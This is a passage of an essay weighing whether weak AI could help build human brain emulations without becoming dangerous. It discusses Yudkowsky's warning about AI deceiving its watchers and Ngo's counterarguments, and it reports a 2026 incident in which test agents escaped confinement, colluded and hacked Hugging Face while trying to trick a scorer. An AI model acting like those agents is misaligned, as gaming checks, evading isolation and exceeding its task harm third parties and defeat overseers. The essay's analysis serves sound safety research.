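An emulation that passed all this would very probably have the volunteer's memories, skills and ordinary judgement. Passing would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave after fifty subjective years, or with more power than any human has ever had. No interview could have shown how the volunteer would behave in those conditions either. Yudkowsky's next point, number 31, is that an intelligence that understands its situation can behave well in order to deceive the people watching it. He means AI, but people can do this too, and so could an emulated person.

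Researchers could test an emulation's character in a way they can't test an ordinary person's. They could start it many times from the same saved state and put it in different staged situations, such as one where it is offered a bribe or seems to have a chance to escape supervision, and it would remember none of the earlier trials. A clever emulation might still suspect a test, and if emulations are conscious, putting one through a thousand staged crises could be a serious wrong.

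Point 30 applies again when the emulations deliver their own work. Suppose a team spends 10,000 researcher-years on alignment and returns with a design for a safe superintelligence. A computer could check any formal proofs, but people outside would have to judge whether the assumptions behind the proofs are true of real AI systems, and they might not be able to do that before the deadline. Yudkowsky is probably right that nobody could fully check such a result, so people would have to trust the emulated researchers. That trust would depend on the faithfulness tests, the volunteers' characters and the many small checks that experts made while weak systems were helping to build the emulations.

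## Is there a level of AI that helps enough and is still safe?

Specialised systems can trace neurons and fit models, but solving the remaining neuroscience problems requires either an AI with broader abilities or human researchers working at their usual speed. A broader AI would still fit the proposal if it became useful for this research before it became dangerous. Whether that can happen depends partly on what "ability" means.

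### Ability as a profile

An AI's ability is a profile of scores, one for each skill that matters:

a = (a₁, a₂, …, aₖ).

A network that traces neurons may read microscope images far better than any human and be unable to plan. Human abilities are much more even, since someone who can plan a harmless project could probably also plan a harmful one.

H is the set of profiles that would speed up emulation decisively, and D is the set that would be dangerous if the AI had bad goals. The invented scores below, out of 10, show how a profile could be in H but not in D.

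| Skill | Needed for decisive help | Needed for a catastrophe | An AI that is useful and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Planning | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Hacking | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Persuasion | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Developers can't set a model's score in each skill separately. They train most general models on huge amounts of text, from which the models learn hacking and persuasion along with biology. A model that reached 8 in biology this way might also reach 8 in everything else.

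Yudkowsky doesn't deny that the AI in the last column could exist. In a 2021 conversation with Ngo about scientific reasoning, he said that people could build almost any kind of mind on purpose if they knew how. His claim is about a third set, R, the profiles that people can reach with the methods they have. He thinks every profile in both H and R is also in D.

### Shallow and deep thought

Yudkowsky bases his view on a distinction between shallow and deep thinking. Shallow thinking means recombining familiar patterns, while deep thinking means discarding the generalisations that governed earlier answers, finding new ways to represent a problem and working out which questions to ask. He thinks science takes some very shallow steps, many medium ones and a few very deep ones, and doesn't work if any kind is missing.

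Yudkowsky's example of a narrow scientific system is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It does that task very well, but it can't invent the new concepts that a science of nanotechnology would require, or use them if somebody else invents them. An AI that could do both, in a field where it hadn't been able to practise, would be thinking deeply. Yudkowsky asks why an AI that powerful wouldn't also notice itself and the humans in the world.

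Ngo thought narrow training might go further than that. He expected AI to become better at research than a person of fairly low intelligence before anyone built AGI. Because that person's brain has nearly the same design as Einstein's, he thought it would be a strange coincidence if narrow training let AI surpass that person but not Einstein. Yudkowsky answered that narrow training probably stops short of both. He thought an AI that produces plausible paragraphs about economics hasn't begun to do science, and that the same is true of many institutions that publish papers in bulk.

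Ngo also expected people to find increasingly clever uses for narrow systems. If they didn't have enough data to train one system, they could train a second to generate more. Yudkowsky called this circular, because the second system would need the same missing data.

Brain emulation has cases that support each of them. Google's artificial axons improved PATHFINDER's tracing, but the system that generated them learned from 1,795 real axons. No comparable set of solved examples exists for puzzles like the oxytocin pulses. Ngo's suggestion works for tasks that already have plenty of examples, which are mostly tasks that weak AI could do anyway.

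They also disagreed about how discoveries happen. One view is that a scientist deliberately pursues a goal by choosing hypotheses and testing them. Another is that discoveries come from flashes of insight, produced by a process that matches patterns without much regard for the consequences. If so, an AI that only had such flashes might be safe.

Yudkowsky said that the first account is true and the second false, because flashes of insight come to people who have been looking in the right places. Ngo granted that this is probably true of human scientists, but suspected that it's because evolution has hardly adapted people to science. In sport, which uses abilities that have been evolving for much longer, a coach decides what to practise and the player does almost everything else by intuition. A neuroscientist could perhaps coach an AI in the same way, choosing the puzzle and relying on the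 AI for hunches.

Yudkowsky couldn't rule out that an AI might do good science by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. He would be very surprised if it did, but he admitted that people are bad at guessing which tasks need deep thought. Many had expected Go to need much deeper thought than it did, while driving turned out to be harder for shallow methods than it looked. This is a reason for him to be less confident in his own guess, since some of the brain's unsolved puzzles may also need only shallow thought.

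Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation, thought much of the disagreement was about how useful shallow systems would become before something dangerous happened.

### Does an AI scientist need goals?

A 2024 report, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, argues more systematically that an AI able to do large-scale science will be dangerous. The argument concerns projects the size of the Manhattan Project and runs roughly as follows.

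1. Such a project meets many obstacles that nobody can list beforehand.
2. People therefore can't tell the AI which steps to take, only what outcome they want.
3. An AI that keeps making progress towards the outcome despite new obstacles must be choosing its actions for their consequences.
4. It must also learn new facts and skills along the way, and mostly decide for itself which ones.
5. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals fit the same behaviour, so the AI will probably end up with a goal that its makers didn't intend.

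In the third step, an AI has a *consequentialist* goal if its success depends only on how things turn out. Write G for success, s for the future state of the world and x for the actions that led to it. Then

P(G | s, x) = P(G | s),

which means that for someone who already knows the outcome, learning what the AI did gives no further information about whether it succeeded. "Produce a working emulation" is a goal of this kind. "Follow this staining procedure" isn't, because following the procedure is the whole task.

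The report's example for the fourth step is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's discovery of how flows of ions produce nerve impulses. They put electrodes inside an axon, which they could do only because some squid have enormous axons. Someone planning an AI's education in advance would have had no obvious reason to include squid. If people decide what the AI learns, the research slows to their speed, but if they approve whatever it asks for, they aren't really supervising it.

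The conclusion is about AI made by current methods, and the report allows that a safe AI scientist is possible in principle. The argument doesn't assume superintelligence. It requires only an AI that can pursue outcomes well enough to finish a very large project.

One reader objected that a chess program also pursues an outcome relentlessly, but does nothing to stop people from switching it off, because it considers only what happens in the game. Research could work the same way. An AI might produce excellent explanations and designs while developers scored only the quality of its work, not what happened afterwards. Having such an AI design a fusion rocket would be much safer than having it build one. The reader also expected training to favour such a system, because going straight from the data to an answer is simpler than predicting how the answer will affect the world.

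The reply was that the rules of chess define a win, whereas nobody knows how to define a good rocket without mentioning what happens when people build it. An AI might instead judge its designs by their effects in an imaginary world similar to the real one, and care only about that world. The report's defenders accepted that this is possible but didn't see why training would be more likely to produce such an AI than one that cares about the real world.

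Emulation includes work of both kinds. A neuron's label is right or wrong whatever anyone does with it, because the neuron was there before the AI saw the picture. An explanation of existing recordings is similar. If an AI suggested that the oxytocin neurons communicate through their dendrites, it would be right even if nobody read the suggestion. The reader is right about this sort of science, which covers more of neuroscience than tracing does.

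The argument is much stronger for an AI that runs the project. To choose the next experiment well, an AI has to reason about the real future, including what the laboratory can afford, how long the tissue will last and what people will be able to do with the result. A project could leave those decisions to people and use AI only to explain data, but human coordinators would slow it down again, and it would still need a way to train the AI. There are too few solved examples to learn from, so the developers would probably start with a general language model, which contains a great deal of information about people as well as neurons.

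### What general agents did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether general agents can do research without a score to improve (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers on AI to an agent that used Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

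The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the original researchers' but discarded them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times and never received an acceptance, but they mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

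Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found almost all the same faults. They plan to test more papers and newer models, which may do better.

Agents do much better when a computer can score the result. For example, some have beaten human experts at making a small language model train faster. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this claim doesn't appear in the 81-page document describing GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities and risks.

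These tests all cover AI research rather than neuroscience. The same method would work for neuroscience if a laboratory gave an agent its recordings and the question of an unpublished paper. A better test for the proposal would compare how long similar mapping projects take with and without general agents, such as the ones Jeffrey Brown is building at MIT, because what matters is how much sooner the work is finished.

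Although these agents failed in their research, others broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. It had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 then took part in the break-in.

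Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' records over six days at OpenAI. They found that the agents had realised the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. As a result, the group achieved things that the investigators doubt any single agent of similar ability could have done. One investigator, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one.

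### Two ways to read the evidence

One reading of these episodes is that AI is becoming dangerous before it can give decisive help to science, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't write a publishable paper in six days, but it was one of the models behind an attack on a real company. If abilities continue to develop in that order, an AI that can supply the missing ideas in neuroscience will arrive after one that can overpower its makers.

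Training may raise some of the dangerous scores faster than the useful ones, even if nobody intends it. An AI can practise hacking millions of times because a computer can check whether each attempt broke into the system, but no computer can reliably check whether an AI has chosen a good research question.

On the other reading, the attack was serious but far from a catastrophe for humanity, so it doesn't show that AI has become dangerous in the relevant sense. The agents were trying to pass a test and made no attempt to seize power. The comparison is also unfair because it sets one agent doing research against hundreds working together on the kind of task OpenAI was testing them on.

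To destroy humanity, an AI would also need to do much more than hack. It would have to carry out a long plan that it could never rehearse, notice when part of it had failed, and use its time and money well. The research agents were bad at all of this. An agent that abandons its best idea after ten hours and leaves half its budget unspent is unlikely to carry out such a plan.

The second reading explains these agents better, but it isn't very reassuring about the next ones. The faults that spoiled their research would also spoil an attempt to take over the world, so developers who fix those faults to get a better scientist will also get a more capable adversary. This is roughly the link between useful and dangerous abilities that Yudkowsky's argument depends on, and it suggests that for general agents, any gap between the useful and dangerous thresholds is narrow. People could also pass through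 that gap without noticing, since experts could judge one agent's answer properly only after months of work on the question.

Neither reading gives much reason to avoid specialised systems such as tracing networks, which couldn't take part in an attack like this one. If danger really is arriving first, an emulation project should use only such systems and let people make the discoveries at their own speed. If it isn't, the project could also use general agents for engineering they already do well, such as writing analysis code. But it would have to test each new model again and confine the agents, so they wouldn't be passively safe even if they were useful. OpenAI had also relied on confinement, and it failed.

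### Safe tools and dangerous results

An AI can be safe even when what it helps make is dangerous. Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it gives people, including the power to make dangerous technologies more easily, and that this danger exists whether or not an AI escapes control. The same reasoning applies to far weaker systems. People could misuse a map of the brain even if the network that helped make it can only label images.

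For brain emulation, the main worry is that someone will use the results to build a misaligned AGI, as in Arbital's example of a brain scan that ends in catastrophe. A complete scan may not be necessary. A *partial emulation* reproduces some part or aspect of the brain without reproducing a person. It might be an accurate model of how one neuron changes over several weeks, or of how a small piece of cortex learns. It couldn't do alignment research, but an AI company might find it very useful.

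The case against emulation research is that partial emulations will almost certainly come first. Some parts of the brain are large, fast-acting and uniform, so researchers can measure them fairly easily, while others are small, slow or rare. Researchers will therefore learn how the brain works piece by piece, and AI companies are well equipped to use each piece, but the benefit of an emulated person comes only when nearly all the pieces are in place.

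A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let V be the benefit of complete success, p its probability, and K the harm done by partial results, which occur whether or not the project succeeds. The project is worthwhile only if

pV − K > 0, or p > K/V.

If the partial results do a tenth as much harm as success would do good, the project needs more than a 10% chance of success to do more good than harm on average. A project that is likely to stop halfway can fail this test even if a finished emulation would be wonderful.

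Weak AI could make the problem worse. Suppose researchers can't discover how a certain kind of synapse changes with experience, so they train a network to fill the gap. The emulation might then behave like the original person for thirty seconds but become steadily less human over the following weeks. It is easier to train such a network to make the whole system perform well than to make it learn as that person would. Each such patch makes the emulation more capable but less like the person people chose to trust.

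A project could try to copy the brain without understanding it. This would be safest, but people who think emulation is feasible usually rely on shortcuts that require understanding. The project could instead keep everything secret until it had finished, but a very large staff would have to keep the secret for many years. A third option is to emulate only the brain's fast electrical activity and leave out the rules of learning. That would give AI developers less to steal, but the emulated researchers couldn't learn.

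One reply is that neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI, but a project close to success would understand far more about the brain than anyone does now. Steven Byrnes shares the worry that research towards emulation could lead to brain-like AGI, but in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) he argues for mapping the brain anyway. He theorises that the cortex and a few other regions run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem do other things, including producing the innate drives behind human social behaviour. A map of an adult cortex mostly records what the algorithm has learned. It gives only indirect evidence of the algorithm itself, just as the billions of numbers inside a trained language model give only indirect evidence of how its developers trained it.

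Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem, unlike the cortex, contain hundreds of specialised circuits, and that a wiring diagram would greatly help researchers work out what each one does. He wants people to understand those regions long before they understand the cortex. Otherwise, somebody may have an algorithm capable of AGI and want to give it something like compassion, without knowing how compassion works in people. At present, he says, almost all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and the other learning regions. Cheap wiring diagrams would be most useful for research on the neglected hypothalamus and brainstem.

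Byrnes also sees some hope for emulation in this. If complete human connectomes already existed when people learned enough to build brain-like AGI, emulation would follow soon after. With very good secrecy and some luck, there might even be a few years when only emulations existed. But he gives several reasons emulation could still take years longer. A developer of brain-like AGI can use an artificial substitute for any part that nobody understands, but an emulation needs the original part. The most natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may also store memories differently from the way neurons do, and converting a person's memories to the new format might damage them.

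His case rests on his own theory of the brain, and his schedule now looks too optimistic. In 2023 he thought whole primate connectomes might be possible in the 2020s, but Schons more recently estimated that even a mouse connectome will take about five more years. The distinction between what a brain has learned and how it learns is still useful for deciding what weak AI should work on. Tracing mostly reveals what a brain has learned, so it is one of the safer jobs, both in how it is done and in what it reveals. Discovering the rules by which synapses change is much riskier, but an emulated researcher can't learn anything without them.
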